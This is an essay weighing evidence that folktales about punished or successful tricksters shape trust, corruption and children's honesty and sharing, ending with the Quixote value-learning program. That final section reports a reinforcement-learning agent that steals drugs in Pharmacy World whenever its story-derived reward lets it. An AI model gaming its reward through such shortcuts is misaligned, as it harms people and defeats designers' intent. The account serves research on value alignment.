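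Whether trickster tales deter cheating depends partly on the plot. Scalise Sugiyama told The Atlantic that the worldwide popularity of tricksters shows how effective it is to tell stories about "rule breakers who get caught and punished". But popularity alone cannot show that the stories change behaviour, and some tricksters go unpunished, such as Skunk, who cheats Coyote out of the meat. The tales would be a poor deterrent if tricksters who cheat their companions usually got away with it.

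## Punished tricksters and trust in 958 oral traditions

Berezkin's catalogue covers peoples all over the world, so it can help show how often tricksters get away with cheating. Michalopoulos and Xue identified the motifs about deceit, hired people to judge how each one ends, and compared the results with how much people in different countries trust one another today. They found more trust in countries where tricksters are more often punished in traditional stories. This fits the idea that stories pass on a norm against cheating, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

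### How online workers judged the motifs

Each motif in the catalogue has a title and a short description. Michalopoulos and Xue searched these for 21 words related to "cheat", "deceive" and "trick", including "betray", "dupe", "fool" and "ruse". They took the words from ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations between words. Of the catalogue's 2,564 motifs, 281 contained at least one of these words.

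They then hired workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. An average of 15 workers classified each motif, typically spending about 25 seconds on it and earning between 8 and 13 cents. To catch workers who weren't reading, the researchers included a text about the sun riding a snail in summer and a bird in winter, with an instruction in the middle to choose a particular answer.

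The workers could classify the character's behaviour as not antisocial, antisocial and successful, antisocial and unsuccessful or punished, or antisocial with no outcome described. "Antisocial" meant absurd, obscene or deceiving. In one motif, known in 26 traditions, an impostor takes the credit for a hero's deeds until a powerful woman from another world arrives, finds the real hero and punishes the impostor. Every worker classified this behaviour as unsuccessful. For another motif, found mainly in the Americas, 78 per cent classified the behaviour as successful and 22 per cent said no outcome was described.

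Michalopoulos and Xue used the most common answer for each motif.

| Most common answer | Motifs | Share of the 224 antisocial motifs |
|---|---|---|
| Antisocial and successful | About 103 | 46% |
| Antisocial and unsuccessful or punished | About 81 | 36% |
| Antisocial, outcome unclear | 46 | 21% |
| Not antisocial | 57 | Excluded |

The three antisocial groups add up to about 230 motifs instead of 224 because Michalopoulos and Xue counted a motif under both answers when the workers split evenly between them. This happened with 22 of the 281 motifs. About six of these ties must have been between two outcomes. The rest were presumably between "not antisocial" and one of the outcomes, so they appear only once among the antisocial motifs.

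The trickster succeeds in about 56 per cent of the motifs with a clear outcome. This percentage is based on kinds of episode and doesn't reflect how often people told them.

The keyword search probably missed some successful deceptions. In a motif from 79 traditions, a weak animal wins a race by clinging unnoticed to the fastest one, but the description contains none of the 21 keywords. The workers also judged episodes without the rest of the story. For example, someone who read only how the fox in *Reinhart Fuchs* catches the cock would call the trick a success, not knowing that the cock escapes.

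### A score for each country

Michalopoulos and Xue used these judgements to score each country. They took the share of its motifs in which the trickster fails or is punished, and subtracted the share in which he succeeds or the outcome is unclear. They describe the subtraction the other way round, but their numbers and conclusions make sense only if a higher score means more punishment.

Most countries are home to several of Berezkin's peoples, so they weighted each people's motifs by its share of the country's population in 2000. For countries such as Brazil and the United States, they used the folklore of the places the settlers' ancestors came from.

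The average country scores −2.5 per cent. Bahrain has the highest score, at 4.2 per cent, and Togo the lowest, at −11.3 per cent. Sri Lanka, Denmark and the Netherlands are also near the top, and Angola, Haiti and Burkina Faso near the bottom.

Michalopoulos and Xue take the negative average to mean that tricksters are more likely to escape punishment than to be punished. But much of the negative value comes from counting unclear outcomes as unpunished. Suppose a country has 100 motifs, of which five punish the trickster, four reward him and three leave the outcome unclear. It scores −2 per cent by their method, but would score +1 per cent without the unclear motifs.

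Real data show the same effect. Marigo and Weill (2025), in *The Trickster's Legacy*, used the workers' judgements to study corruption but kept the unclear motifs separate. For the average firm in their sample, 4.2 per cent of the motifs in the local tradition have a trickster who fails, 4.4 per cent have one who succeeds, and 2.3 per cent are unclear. The average score is −0.2 per cent without the unclear motifs and would be about −2.6 per cent if they counted as unpunished. Berezkin wanted to trace where stories had travelled, so he had no particular reason to mention a punishment in his description, even one that every listener expected.

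The scores of individual peoples can also depend on very few motifs. The median people has about 62, so changing one motif from unclear to punished would move its score by more than three percentage points. One people, presumably the Yeyi with their single motif, scores −100 per cent because all its recorded motifs are unpunished tricks.

### Trust, income and night-time light

The main measure of trust comes from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, in which interviewers ask whether most people can be trusted. Across 104 countries, Michalopoulos and Xue found that a score one standard deviation higher is associated with about 0.35 standard deviations more trust. That is, for each extra percentage point on the score, the share of people who say most people can be trusted is about 1.9 percentage points higher.

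The size of this association is typical for research relating the distant past to the present. *Persistence a critical review* (2023) estimates that the average association in such studies is about 0.28 standard deviations. Michalopoulos and Xue say that the score explains about 20 per cent of the variation in trust between countries, but that figure comes from a model that also includes the number of publications Berezkin consulted and when the first one appeared. A correlation of 0.35 by itself would explain about 12 per cent.

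They repeated the analysis with other outcomes and other groups of people. In the table, "weaker" means the result passes a lenient statistical test (the 10 per cent level) but not the usual one (5 per cent).

| Compared | Outcome | Number | Result of the stricter comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Trust, World and European Values Surveys | 104 | Holds within continents |
| Countries | Trust, Global Preference Survey | 76 | Weaker within continents |
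| Countries | Income per head | 160 | Holds within continents, but about half the size |
| Children of immigrants | Trust | 6,554 | Holds after controlling for age, sex, health and religion |
| Children of immigrants | Income | 4,720 | Significant only with those controls |
| Peoples | Night-time light in 2008 | 942 | Weaker within countries |
| Peoples | Historical size of communities | 578 | Weaker within countries |

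The two trust surveys agree only moderately, with a correlation of 0.49 across the 63 countries in both. The score's association with both surveys is therefore somewhat reassuring.

The children of immigrants were adults born in Europe whose parents had both come from the same foreign country, and 117 countries of origin were represented. Michalopoulos and Xue compared people who lived in the same European country and were surveyed in the same round. Those whose parents came from countries with more punished tricksters in their oral traditions were more trusting. Differences between European governments or economies cannot explain this result, because the comparison was within each country.

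The results for peoples don't concern trust, though they are often grouped with the results that do. No survey measures trust among hundreds of peoples worldwide, so Michalopoulos and Xue instead used the brightness of an area's lights at night, which indicates economic activity, and community size in older ethnographic records. Within countries, the associations are small, at about 0.08 standard deviations.

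One of their examples, Afghanistan, shows how indirect the evidence from night-time light is. Of the three peoples catalogued there, the Nuristani live in the brightest area and have more punished than unpunished tricksters in their stories. Speakers of Pamir languages, with a score of nearly −5 per cent, live in the darkest. But the researchers measured light within 200 kilometres of the centre of each people's territory. Much of the light in a circle that wide around Nuristan probably comes from Kabul and Peshawar and has little to do with the Nuristani or their stories.

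### Why punished tricksters might not mean trust

Michalopoulos and Xue ask whether a people whose stories often punish tricksters should be trusting or distrustful. They argue that stories reflect the way of life a community has settled into, so frequent punishment shows a low tolerance for cheating. Such stories could also accompany distrust, because people who are often cheated have good reason to tell stories about catching cheats, and a child who hears many of these stories might conclude that the world is full of cheats.

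The results support their answer. But if the association had been reversed, the first explanation would have seemed just as natural. Scalise Sugiyama's theory of tricksters has a similar weakness.

Other features of folklore could also have matched the surveys. In an appendix, Michalopoulos and Xue describe having a computer search thousands of word groups for those that best predicted trust. For the World Values Survey, it selected groups around "privacy" and "oblige", which might relate to trust, but also around "monthly", "march" and "sting". For the Global Preference Survey, it selected quite different words. They give this instability as a reason for using human readers instead. It also shows how easily a feature can match differences in trust by chance when there are thousands of features and only about a hundred countries. The trickster score has a much better rationale than "monthly",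 so a coincidence is less likely, but still possible.

A people can also approve of honesty and still enjoy a successful trick. *Folktales as indigenous pedagogic tools for educating school children* quotes Nso parents in Cameroon on the tales they tell at home. In one, a rice farmer catches the birds that eat his crop by lying down with an animal's intestines on his stomach and pretending to be dead. The parent tells it as a lesson in wisdom. Another parent teaches children not to lie with a tale about a tortoise who lies to the king every day to win favours, until he is caught and locked up. If both tales were in the catalogue, the farmer's tale would lower the Nso score and the tortoise's would raise it, but neither parent was recommending dishonesty.

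Who benefits from the trick can matter too. Marigo and Weill mention a motif in which a swallow steals fire for people, which most of the workers classified as successful antisocial behaviour. The swallow resembles the Agta monkey, who tricks a giant to protect his friends. Listeners could take such a story as praise for helping others, but it counts the same in the score as a story about a man who robs his neighbour.

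### Tricksters and corruption

Trust and corruption are closely related, so *The trickster's legacy* (Marigo and Weill 2026) tested whether folklore is also associated with bribery. It used World Bank surveys of 82,922 firms in 125 countries and matched each firm to the nearest of Berezkin's peoples, which linked the firms to 287 peoples in all. Firms reported more corruption where antisocial characters succeed in more of the local motifs, and less where such characters fail in more of them.

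The associations are small. In their 2025 working paper, Marigo and Weill estimate that when the share of motifs with successful tricksters is ten percentage points higher, a firm is about two points more likely to call corruption a major obstacle. About 29 per cent of firms did so. Successful tricksters make up only 4.4 per cent of motifs on average, so a ten-point difference between two peoples is very large.

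A ten-point rise in the share of motifs with unclear outcomes is associated with a fall of about ten points in the probability that a firm calls corruption a major obstacle, roughly five times the change associated with successful or punished tricksters. Marigo and Weill treat these motifs as a control and draw no conclusion from them. But the result is hard to reconcile with Michalopoulos and Xue's method, which counts unclear outcomes as unpunished and so as a sign of tolerance for cheating. When Marigo and Weill measured corruption by the size of bribes instead, unclear motifs were associated with more corruption.

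They also examined which firms paid bribes. Firms were more likely to pay when an official asked for a bribe, and more likely to offer one unasked, where tricksters succeed more often in the stories. The share of tricksters who are punished was not significantly associated with either, though a higher share was associated with smaller reported payments. If stories of punishment deter cheating, one would expect them to affect whether people pay bribes at all.

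All the firms near one people share the same folklore score, so the study's 82,922 firms have only 287 different scores. The main tables in the working paper list no adjustment for this, so the margins of error are probably too narrow.

Marigo and Weill tried to rule out other causes by predicting each people's folklore from that of its neighbours within 1,000 kilometres. This works only if the neighbours' stories are related to local corruption solely through the local stories. That assumption is hard to accept, because neighbours often share a religion, a former empire and trading partners, any of which could affect corruption directly.

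They also argue that corruption cannot have caused the folklore, because the stories come from much older sources. This rules out an effect of today's bribery on tales that collectors wrote down a century ago, but a long-standing habit of bribery could have influenced both those tales and how firms behave now. The working paper's abstract examines how folklore "influences" corruption, while the 2026 article's abstract more cautiously describes folklore as "associated with" it.

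The corruption study extends Michalopoulos and Xue's work but does not independently replicate it, because it uses the same judgements of the same motifs. Marigo and Weill (2025) also used those judgements in *Once upon a loan*. They found that firms in societies with more trusting folklore were more likely to have loans approved but less likely to apply for them. They suggest that fewer firms apply because people who trust one another can borrow informally. A stronger replication would have new readers classify the motifs, preferably people who grew up with the stories and knew how they ended.

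### Neighbouring traditions

Denmark and the Netherlands both have high scores for punished tricksters and are among the most trusting countries in the world. But they also share many stories and a good deal of history, so they are not fully independent confirmations of the theory.

Neighbouring peoples have much in common, including their tricksters. In *Biogeographical distributions of trickster animals*, Shibasaki, Nakadai and Nakawake compared 455 records of trickster animals from Berezkin's catalogue, including skunks, ravens and spiders, with the ranges of the real animals. They found that people mostly tell of trickster animals that live nearby, and that a trickster's presence in one place also depends on its presence in the surrounding area. Michalopoulos and Xue report that a people and its nearest neighbour belong to the same language family in 57 per cent of cases, and that a people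 tends to have more motifs about storms, ice or crops if its nearest neighbour does.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how misleading such similarities can be. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a map and gave each one a "historical" value and a "modern" value. The two sets of values were random and unrelated to each other, but nearby towns had similar values. A standard test that ignores distance should find a significant link in about 5 per cent of the simulations, but it found one in about 38 per cent.

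Conley and Kelly re-examined a leading result from each of 30 published studies linking the distant past to the present. After they allowed for geography, only two were still significant at the usual level. They stress that this does not disprove the other 28, because an effect may exist even if the data are too poor to measure it.

Michalopoulos and Xue's main result on trust has the same vulnerability. They corrected for distance when they tested whether folklore reflects the natural environment, and most of those results held up, but they report no such correction for trust. Their estimate for trust is about 3.9 times its standard error. In Conley and Kelly's random data, about one simulation in ten produced a link that strong. Real countries may resemble their neighbours less than the imaginary towns did, which would lower the risk. Comparing countries only within continents removes part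 of the problem, and the association then remains in one survey of trust but weakens in the other.

### Woolcock's objections

Michael Woolcock, a social scientist at the World Bank, responded to the study in the Bank's *On folklore and 'Folklore' (QJE, forthcoming)*. He called it interesting and innovative and left the statistical details to others, but he was concerned about how people might use the results and what the method leaves out.

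Colonial governments partly justified their rule by claiming that other peoples were poor because of how they understood the world. Woolcock's first concern is that finding more stories about successful cheats among poorer peoples could serve the same purpose, although he accepts that Michalopoulos and Xue do not suggest this. He also warns that measuring a culture can change it. In India, caste had been fairly fluid until the colonial census required people to tick a box, which helped turn it into a fixed political identity.

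Both points are good reasons to be cautious about policy, especially any attempt to improve a people's stories, but they do not show that the association with trust is false.

Woolcock also criticises the evidence more directly, describing the study's coverage as "a mile wide and an inch deep" and asking what the stories mean to the people who tell them. Michalopoulos and Xue have a partial answer, because their broad catalogue does record some real features of people's lives. Peoples within 100 kilometres of an earthquake zone have nearly twice the average share of motifs about earthquakes, and peoples in cold regions have about twice as many motifs about ice and frost as those in warmer ones.

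But these checks only cover what a story mentions. A reader from outside the culture can tell from a sentence that a story is about ice, but not whether the people who told it admired the trickster who fell through. When Yellowman explained Coyote's eyes to Toelken, or Hollow Horn Bear told his daughter that she had been Iktomi, they added a judgement that no plot summary would have included.

Michalopoulos and Xue took other precautions, but these also don't show what a story means to its tellers. They controlled for the number of publications on each people's folklore and the date of the earliest one, which helps if some traditions are better recorded than others. They also compared peoples within the same country, where the quality of collecting probably varies less.

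Woolcock also asks by what mechanism old stories could affect material conditions today. The study does not establish one.

### Whether stories cause trust

Michalopoulos and Xue make inconsistent causal claims. They write that people who "grew up listening to" stories of failed tricksters are more trusting, although they had no information about which stories anyone had heard. Elsewhere they say more carefully that folklore may be one of the ways norms pass between generations.

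Trust could also have influenced the stories. In a community where people rarely cheat and neighbours punish those who do, a tale in which the cheat is caught may seem more believable. Tellers would then keep the punishment because it fits what they know, and the stories would reflect trust without causing it. This is compatible with Michalopoulos and Xue's own argument that stories reflect a settled way of life.

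Something else could also have produced both the trust and the stories of punished tricksters. Elsewhere in the study, Michalopoulos and Xue found more motifs about punishment and reward among peoples who believed in powerful gods, and more punished tricksters among peoples who had historically lived in larger communities. Religion, courts and markets might all have encouraged people to deal honestly with strangers and to tell stories in which dishonesty fails. The comparison of countries does not control for any of these.

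Another possible explanation is that collectors and editors changed the tales. In countries where publishers sold folktales to families, editors had a reason to make villains suffer, as Wilhelm Grimm did with Cinderella's stepsisters. Controlling for the date and number of publications does not account for how much collectors and editors revised the texts.

The children of immigrants provide the best evidence against some of these explanations. Two people born in Germany, one with Turkish parents and one with Polish parents, live under the same laws and deal with the same police. If one is more trusting, German institutions alone cannot explain the difference, unless they treat the two differently. But people often treat immigrants differently depending on where their families came from, and someone who has faced more hostility has good reason to trust others less.

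Parents can also pass on trust or distrust without telling stories. A child may learn to be wary of strangers from a mother who always counts her change. The interviewers did not ask the 6,554 respondents which tales they had heard at home, so nobody can tell whether those who grew up hearing about punished tricksters were more trusting than others from the same country.

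## What children learn from moral tales in experiments

Unlike survey researchers, psychologists can control which tales children hear. They read one story to some children and a different story to others, then watch what the children do. These experiments are the most direct evidence of whether children adopt the norms in stories, but adults chose nearly all the stories because they encourage honesty or sharing.

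### The toy behind the child's back

*Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on honesty, with 268 children aged three to seven in two Canadian cities. Each child sat facing away from a table and guessed which toy was on it from the sound the toy made. The first two toys were easy, such as a duck that quacked. For the third, the experimenter played music from a greeting card, which gave no clue. She then said she had to fetch a storybook from her car and told the child not to turn round. A hidden camera showed that 198 of the children peeked during the minute she was away.

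When the experimenter came back, she covered the toy and read the child one of four stories. In "Pinocchio", a puppet's nose grows whenever he lies. In "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that nobody believes him when a wolf comes, and it eats him and his sheep. In "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", young George admits to his father that he cut down the tree, and his father praises him for telling the truth. The control group heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", which in its usual form doesn't involve lying. Of the three stories about honesty, only "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" is a traditional folktale. Pinocchio comes from a nineteenth-century Italian novel, and one of Washington's early biographers seems to have made up the cherry tree story.

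The experimenter then asked whether the child had peeked. Only the Washington story significantly increased confessions. About half of the peekers who heard it confessed, compared with about 30 per cent of those who heard the control story, according to a later summary by Sai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) in *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children*. Lee and colleagues had expected all three moral stories to help, and thought the wolf story might have an especially strong effect on older children, who understand death better.

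Lee and colleagues call this effect modest. They also say children who heard the Washington story were more than three times less likely to lie, which makes the effect sound much larger. That figure is a ratio of odds, not of percentages, and its plausible range is 1.4 to 6.9. Even after the most effective story, about half of the children who had peeked denied it.

### Praise for honesty and punishment for lying

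The Washington story is the only one of the three in which somebody benefits from telling the truth. To test whether this mattered, Lee and colleagues read another 60 children a version in which George denies cutting down the tree. His father finds out, takes away his axe and says he is very disappointed. Children who heard this version were not significantly more honest than the control group.

Lee and colleagues concluded that stories work better when they emphasise the benefits of honesty than when they emphasise the costs of lying. This is plausible, but the new ending changed two things: George lies instead of confessing, and his father punishes him instead of praising him. The original story may have worked because it showed children how to confess, and it might have worked without the praise. Lee and colleagues also compared each version with the control story but did not report comparing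 the two endings directly.

The children also may not have learned a norm. A child who has just peeked knows that lying is wrong, or at least that adults say so, and may mainly worry about getting into trouble. A story about a punished liar doesn't make confessing seem safe. The Washington story suggests that an adult who hears the truth will be pleased, so it may have changed what the children expected the experimenter to do without changing what they thought was right.

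If stories of punished lying usually have no effect, hearing them may not explain the link that Michalopoulos and Xue found between punished tricksters and trust.

### Honesty experiments in other countries

Researchers have since run similar experiments elsewhere, with mixed results. Sai and colleagues worked with kindergarten children in eastern China. Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025) tested older Chinese children in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, and in *Do Stories About Lying and Honesty Reduce Lie-Telling Behaviors in Children?*, Aydin (2024) studied children in Turkey.

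| Study | Country and ages | Effect of a story about praised honesty | Effect of stories about punished lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Canada, 3–7 | About 50% confessed, against 30% in the control group | None significant |
| Sai and colleagues | China, 5–6 | 36% confessed, against 8% | None significant |
| Liang and colleagues | China, 7–11 | 79% were honest, against 43% | None significant |
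| Aydin | Turkey, 4–5 | None significant | "Pinocchio" reduced lying, but "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" had no significant effect |

Sai and colleagues replaced the Western stories with Chinese ones. In the honesty story, Guo Moruo admits to picking his uncle's flowers, and his uncle praises him. In the lying story, Sima Guang falsely tells his father that he has found an easier way to peel walnuts, and his father punishes him. Of the 36 children who heard the honesty story, 13 confessed, compared with five of the 36 who heard the lying story. The difference was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues did not report this direct comparison. But Guo Moruo had broken a rule, as the children had, while Sima Guang was only boasting. The children may have responded to the honesty story partly because it was closer to their own situation.

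Liang and colleagues counted children who never peeked as honest, so their percentages are not comparable with the others. They also tried the changed Washington ending, and 60 per cent of the children who heard it were honest, compared with 43 per cent of the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 50 children heard the changed ending, and the result is as compatible with a moderate benefit as with none. No story had a significant effect among the 11-year-olds, perhaps because nearly all of them were honest anyway.

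Aydin told the stories before the children had a chance to peek, which is closer to how parents use them, since parents don't usually wait for a child to break a rule. With this order, "Pinocchio" worked better than the story about honesty. A threat may be more useful to a child who has not yet done anything wrong. But Aydin's results do not separate children who peeked from those who did not, so "Pinocchio" may have reduced lying simply by discouraging peeking. The control group also heard no story, so those children had less time to settle down before the game.

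Other experiments found no benefit. Sai and colleagues mention a Romanian experiment where neither kind of story made children aged three to six more likely to confess. They suggest that children may need a human character from their own culture, since the studies that found no effect used an imaginary prince or animals.

Researchers also disagree about whether a story alone is enough to promote honesty. In Lee and colleagues' study, the experimenter told the children after the Washington story that she wanted them to be like George. Ding, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty*, tested 383 children aged three to six and found that stories worked only with this kind of encouragement. Sai and colleagues found an effect without it. When they then added a remark that the experimenter would be happy if the child told the truth, the confession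 rate stayed about the same, at 37 per cent.

If Ding and colleagues are right, children may respond mainly to an adult's endorsement of the character. Comments like Hollow Horn Bear's remark to his daughter about Iktomi would then matter as much as the plot.

### Sharing stickers after a story

Larsen, Lee and Ganea (2018) tested whether a story about sharing makes children more generous, and whether it matters if the characters are animals. Blad (2017), in *Reading & Literacy Report Roundup*, reports that they divided 96 children aged four to six into three groups. One group heard a story in which a selfish young raccoon learns to share. Another heard the same story with human characters in the pictures, and the third heard a book about seeds. Before the reading, each child chose ten stickers and could give some to another child. Afterwards, each child received ten more and could give again.

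Children who heard the human version gave more the second time, and those who heard the animal version gave less. But Pacific Standard's *Anthropomorphized Animals Fail to Teach Altruism* reports that giving also fell in the group that heard about seeds. Children seem to have been less willing to give a second time, and only the human story overcame this reluctance. The raccoon story did have some effect on children who thought of such animals as like people. They shared more than the other children who heard it, according to the University of Toronto's *Choosing Dora over Franklin*.

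This result matters for folktales because many of them are about animals. If children do not apply the lesson of a story about a raccoon to themselves, they may learn little generosity from the Agta story of the pig and the seacow, and little dishonesty from stories about the fox.

Russell and Cain, in *The Animals in Moral Tales*, tested the idea again with 179 children aged three to seven at six rural English schools. They used the animal and human versions of the raccoon story and wrote two control versions with the same pictures, in which the main character is too busy instead of too selfish. The controls let them separate the effect of the character from that of the lesson, which the first study could not do.

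On average, children gave away 2.0 of their ten stickers before the story and 2.5 afterwards, though 40 per cent gave none after the story. Children who heard about humans sharing increased their gifts the most, by about one sticker, while the other three groups' averages rose by 0.2 to 0.5. But individual children varied so much that neither the type of character nor the lesson had a significant effect in the main analysis. In a further analysis of 171 of the children, the sharing stories had a small effect that only just reached significance.

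Russell and Cain also asked the children to retell the story, and 87 per cent of them mentioned its theme of sharing at least once. Those who mentioned it more often were not more generous.

In a Chinese experiment by Yao and Enright (2020), which Russell and Cain describe, children who heard animal stories about generosity shared more stickers than a control group, whether the generous character ended up better or worse off. This result further challenges the idea that only stories with human characters influence children's behavior. The character's outcome may matter more in stories about honesty, because a child who confesses risks punishment and so has reason to care how the confession turned out in the story, while a child who gives away a sticker already knows what they will lose.

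### Whether children find the moral

In *Moral Theme Comprehension in Children*, Narvaez, Gleason and colleagues (1999) tested the common assumption among adults that the moral of a story is obvious. Their participants were 50 American third-graders, aged about eight and a half, 54 fifth-graders, aged nearly eleven, and 28 adults. They wrote four new stories rather than use Aesop's fables, because they were interested in how people should treat one another and the fables mostly teach prudence, such as not being fooled.

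In one story, a girl called Kim receives too much change at a petrol station and has to decide whether to keep it. The intended moral is to be honest even with strangers. After each story, participants read four shorter ones and had to choose the one with the same lesson. For Kim's story, the right answer was about someone returning somebody else's sweets. In one wrong answer, a character pays a restaurant bill and gets change, so the events are similar to Kim's but the lesson is different.

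Across the four stories, the third-graders chose correctly 11 per cent of the time, the fifth-graders 45 per cent and the adults 91 per cent. The third-graders did worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing because they consistently preferred the story with the same events. Differences in reading ability did not fully explain the gap between the third-graders and the fifth-graders.

Participants also chose two morals for each story from a list. The third-graders averaged 2.7 correct choices out of eight, when guessing would have given them about two. The wrong choices for Kim included a warning that "you might get caught if you keep money that isn't yours" and a promise that parents would reward her later. Narvaez and colleagues found that younger children were more attracted to such morals, which concern punishment or personal gain. A child drawn to them might well think "Frau Holle"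 is about how to get gold.

Younger children can also take a story's lesson too literally. In *Explaining the moral of the story*, Walker and Lombrozo (2017) describe an experiment in which five-year-olds watched a television programme about a three-legged dog. The other characters fear the dog at first and later accept it. The programme was meant to encourage tolerance, but children said the lesson was to "be kind to three-legged dogs".

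The Washington story affected children as young as three despite these results, perhaps because they did not have to find a general moral in it. In the story, George did something he shouldn't have and confessed when an adult asked him about it. Minutes later the children were in almost the same situation, and the experimenter told them to be like George. They could have copied him without learning anything that would help them decide what to do with extra change.

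### Asking children to explain

Walker and Lombrozo tested whether a simple question could help children see past a story's details to its lesson. In their first study, 48 children aged five and six heard an illustrated story. One of the stories was about Jocko, a short boy whom the tall people of a village refuse to play with until they learn to accept him. In the middle of the story and at the end, the experimenter asked half the children to explain an event ("why was Jocko sad?") and the other half only to confirm it ("was Jocko sad?"). The children who explained averaged 2.7 out of 4 on four tests of whether they had understood the lesson, compared with 1.8 for the others.

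The second study had 96 children and added a group whom the experimenter told the moral. The children who explained averaged 3.6 out of 5, those who were told the moral 3.0, and those who only confirmed events 2.9. The advantage was clearest on the hardest test, in which children chose between a short story with the same characters but a different lesson and one with new characters but the same lesson. All three groups remembered the story equally well, so the children who explained had not just paid more attention.

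The researchers also asked the children what to do in a situation outside the story. Some children had heard about families who each paint in one colour and make a better picture by combining their colours. The experimenter then told them that she and her brother had a dollar each and wanted to buy flowers for their mother, but a big bunch cost two dollars. In situations like this, 84 per cent of the children who had explained events in the story applied its lesson, compared with 72 per cent of those who had heard the moral and 63 per cent of the rest. Only the difference between 84 and 63 per cent was statistically significant.

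Only 9 per cent of the explanations in the second study mentioned the lesson. Walker and Lombrozo suggest that looking for a reason led children to think about the story more generally, even when they gave a reason about a detail.

This gives some support to the Navajo speakers who told Webster that people take a moral more seriously when they work it out themselves. It also suggests that Perrault's closing verses may have been less useful to children than a parent who stopped to ask why the king believed the cat. But Walker and Lombrozo tested what children understood, not how they behaved, and all their stories had an agreeable lesson. Explaining why the cat's lies worked could teach a child either the dangers of flattery or how to lie better.

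### A liar who prospers

None of these experiments tested a tale in which someone lies successfully and is better off for it. The table sorts the honesty stories by what the main character does and how it turns out, and folktales fill the two cells that would otherwise be empty.

| | The character does well | The character does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | Washington, Guo Moruo | Not tested (the stepsister in "Morozko") |
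| Lies | Not tested ("Puss in Boots") | "Pinocchio", "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", Sima Guang, the changed Washington ending |

The closest experiment, described in NUS's *Tails of truth* (2025), involved more than 200 children aged three to six in Singapore. Some children heard the Washington story with a human, an elephant or a rat as the hero. The control group heard a version in which the boy does not confess. The human version worked better than the animal ones for children aged three and four, but the type of character made no difference to those aged five and six.

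Sai and colleagues explain the older children's result by noting that many who heard the control version confessed. Hearing about a boy who kept quiet evidently did not make most of them do the same. But this is weak evidence about trickster tales, because the experiment had no neutral story for comparison, and a story about a boy who keeps quiet about a tree is much less entertaining than one about a trickster who wins a castle.

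The most relevant test for the tales of the fox, the cat and the master thief is therefore missing. Researchers could read "Puss in Boots" to some children and a neutral story to others, leave them alone with the toy, and count the lies. If Rousseau was right about the fox and the crow, the children who heard about the cat should lie more. La Fontaine's moral and Scalise Sugiyama's theory suggest measuring whether the children become harder to fool. A child might learn both to lie and to avoid being fooled, and an experiment that counted only lies could not detect the second effect.

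### One story, once

Lee and colleagues, like most of the others, questioned the children within minutes of reading to them. Sauter and colleagues (2020) followed children for longer. They read a short moral story and promised that honesty would bring future rewards. Honesty rose briefly and then fell back, according to the Behaviorist Book Club's *Temporary, inconsistent, and null effects of a moral story and instruction*. This is limited evidence, but it gives no reason to expect a single reading to have a lasting effect.

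The setting may also have exaggerated the immediate effects, because a child who has just heard an adult read about honesty can probably guess what answer the adult wants. The lie studied was nearly always a denial of having peeked, so the results may not apply to a child who cheats a friend or makes up an excuse.

A single reading by a researcher, whether from a picture book or from slides as in Liang and colleagues' study, is a weak test of tales that children hear repeatedly at home. The teller at home is usually someone the children love, and they can see whether that person follows the tale's advice.

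But repeated teaching may not be enough either. Walker and Lombrozo describe a school programme in which pupils discussed the theme of a different story with their teacher in each of 14 lessons. Afterwards the second- and third-graders still could not apply a theme to real life or identify one that the lessons had not covered.

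## Quixote, a program rewarded for acting out stories

In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Georgia Tech computer scientists Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed that a program able to understand stories could learn the values that a culture holds tacitly. Adults who read moral tales to children similarly hope the children will pick up values that nobody has spelled out.

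This is a form of value learning, in which a machine infers what people value from evidence instead of having the values written in by hand. That is difficult to do by hand because nobody can list everything a machine should not do. Riedl's usual example was a robot that has to fetch a prescription as quickly as possible. According to Georgia Tech's press release of the same title (2016), the fastest method is to rob the pharmacy, unless somebody has ruled it out. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, Riedl (2016) wrote that humanity has no user manual to scan into a computer, but it does have the collected fiction of its societies.

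Riedl and Harrison tested the idea with an early experimental program called Quixote, which could not read a novel or even a folktale. Riedl told Science Friday, in *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), that they named it after Cervantes's Don Quixote, who reads stories about knights and adopts their values.

### From stories to rewards

Quixote used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, that depends on what it does. Over many thousands of attempts, it settles on the behaviour that earns the most total reward.

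The difficulty is deciding what to reward. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, started with short stories about a single task, which online workers had written in simple sentences. Software grouped sentences with similar meanings into events, discarded sentences that fitted no group, and worked out which events could follow which. It then compared the wording of each event with the actions available in a virtual world and dropped any event that had no match.

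The remaining plots formed a tree. They shared a beginning and branched wherever the stories differed, so each path from the root to a tip was one acceptable plot. The program earned a reward for every action that took it a step further along a path, and lost a point for any other action. It could not earn endless rewards by walking in and out of the bank, because the tree recorded its progress. The program was free to find the quickest route between events.

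### Pharmacy World

Pharmacy World is a simple grid containing a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The program has to bring medicine home. Strong drugs are better than weak ones, but buying them requires both a prescription and money, and a medical examination produces no prescription a quarter of the time. The program can also steal what it needs, which takes fewer steps.

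For this test, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in a second paper, *Learning from Stories*, wrote 213 stories themselves. The program received up to ten points for each new event, depending on how many stories included it. After 200,000 practice runs, it went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drugs and went home. If both the clinic and the doctor failed to give it a prescription, it bought the weak drugs.

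The researchers also showed people recordings of Quixote beside recordings of a program rewarded only for bringing drugs home, and asked which seemed more humanlike. Viewers chose Quixote in 74 of 108 comparisons and the other program in 20. They were not asked which program behaved better.

The researchers could delete most single events from the tree without making a difference, but when they deleted withdrawing money or buying either kind of drug, the program went back to stealing. It also stole when the software matched "buy strong drugs" to both picking them up and paying for them, unless the reward for paying was high enough to make up for the extra step.

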